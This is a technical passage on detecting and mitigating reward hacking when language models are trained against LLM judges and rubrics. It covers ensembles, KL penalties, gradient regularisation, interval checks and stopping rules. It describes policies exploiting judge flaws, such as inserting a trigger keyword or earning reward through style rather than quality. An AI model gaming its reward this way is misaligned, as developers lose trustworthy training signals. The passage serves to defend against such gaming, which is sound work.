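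Gupta and Joshi report results from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that separate the two problems. A weak judge accepted 10.3% of the medical criteria that a panel of leading models judged unmet and rejected 6.8% of those the panel judged met, so its Youden's J was 0.83. But as training continued, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not actually met rose from 39% to 65%.

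A strong medical judge showed no such increase. But when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained policy's on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the criteria more reliably, but the policy had improved on those criteria without improving its answers overall. The other judges were also language models, and Gupta and Joshi warn that some of the paper's results rest on a single seed or one pairing of policy and judge.

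A developer can test for judge errors and rubric errors separately. To find judge errors, the developer has people or a stronger judge mark the same responses against the same criteria. To find rubric errors, the developer has people who have not seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training. If the first test confirms the verdicts but people prefer the earlier answers, the rubric needs rewriting. Using a reference answer to write the rubric appears to help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench with rubrics written from a reference answer and 32.0 with rubrics written without one.

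### Reference checks and early stopping

Exploiting the judge raises the reward it gives, so the developer has to rely on regular checks by the reference evaluator to notice the exploitation. In the earlier 500-step example with 256,000 responses, checking 400 responses every 25 steps would add only 8,000 evaluations, or about 3%.

Stopping early and restoring the best saved version helps when quality rises and then falls, but it cannot add improvements that the judge never rewarded. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, the checker that accepted near misses approved almost everything by about step 50, so stopping early would have saved computing time but not produced a better policy.

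### The KL penalty

The KL penalty slows the policy's movement toward an exploit, but it also changes the effect of random errors. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with a penalty settles where the pull of the reward, which is proportional to J, balances the pull of the reference model. A judge with a J of 0.3 therefore leaves the policy closer to its starting point than one with a J of 0.6, however long the run lasts. If J is negative, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the reward useful.

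### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The reward was their average, their minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose one response exploits a flaw in one of five models and gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, while a better response gets 2.5 from all five. The exploit ranks higher by average score, 3 to 2.5, but the better response ranks higher by minimum score, 2.5 to 2. The better response also ranks higher under the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5, 2.5 to 1, because the exploit's scores have a variance of 4.

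The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference. With the minimum or the disagreement penalty, PPO over-optimized less than with a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped over-optimization without noticeably reducing quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. These results held even when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

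The five models had the same base and the same data, so they shared any mistake learned from the data. An ensemble mainly protects against flaws that differ from one training run to the next. Judging also takes five times as much computing, which is practical with small reward models but rarely with large generative judges. Egashira and colleagues' result with the inconsistent rule suggests a variant that needs less computing, in which two unrelated judges take turns at random, so that exploiting a flaw in one of them earns a reward only half the time. None of the experiments above tested this.

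### Gradient regularization

Another method changes how the policy learns and leaves the judge alone. A policy can earn a high reward in a way that survives small changes to its weights, or in a way that a small change would destroy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the second kind of reward often comes from a judge's mistake, because slight changes to a response rarely change its true quality much. They therefore penalize the size of the gradient:

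$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] \big\rVert^2$$

The size of the gradient measures how sharply the reward changes with the weights. To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights, so each update takes more computation. The method needs no reference model.

In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned school arithmetic from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. Without regularization, the gradient grew sharply as the policy began to exploit the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. Regularization prevented the collapse and produced a better final policy. Ackermann and colleagues report that it also outperformed a KL penalty with both reward models and rule-based rewards.

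Their theoretical argument for gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. They also acknowledge that the argument does not rule out mistakes that reward a wide range of bad responses. A judge that prefers all long answers might be such a case. Gradient regularization therefore looks most useful against narrow exploits, and a developer should test it with the intended judge before relying on it.

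### Trusted checks at intervals

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker every 10 steps, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the run with keyword B still collapsed, though slightly more slowly. Preventing that collapse required using the exact checker every 2 steps.

The policy usually kept the exploit despite the trusted steps, learning to include the trigger and also solve the problem. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so the steps it scored produced no advantages, and the policy learned only from the trusted steps. With a trusted check every 10 steps, nine tenths of the run may contribute almost nothing, which explains the delay.

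If a large judge were the trusted judge in the earlier $6,720 example, using it every 10 steps would cost about $672 and every 2 steps about $3,360, plus the cost of the small judge. Unlike escalation, this method also checks cases where the small judge is confident. But the exact checker in the experiment was never wrong, and a large judge may share the small one's mistakes, so using it at the same intervals may not be enough.

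### When to stop a run

No experiment has tested a complete set of stopping rules. The following ones are inferences from the failures described above.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge's reward rises while the reference score falls at two checks in a row | Stop and go back to the best saved version |
| J on the policy's current responses is no longer clearly above zero | Stop, because more steps will not help |
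| Many responses turn into the same phrase or no longer attempt the task | Stop immediately |
| The judge accepts nearly everything and the reference score has leveled off | Pause and replace the judge |
| Criterion verdicts are correct, but people prefer the starting model's answers | Stop and rewrite the rubric |
| The gradient suddenly grows | Run a reference check at once and read the highest-scoring responses |
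| Rephrasing responses removes much of the gain in reward | Do the same |

The rephrasing test needs only a sample of stored responses and another model to reword them. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rewording, which means the policy had earned that share through style. The size of the fall matters for the first sign. With 400 prompts and a success rate near 50%, chance alone rarely produces a drop of 7 points between two checks.

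Slow progress is not on the list, since random errors also cause it. The developer can measure J and let the run continue if J is well above zero.

After a model learns to exploit the judge, training should restart from a version of the model saved before the trigger became common. Retraining the judge on correctly labeled examples of the responses that exploited it also helps. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, this reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.
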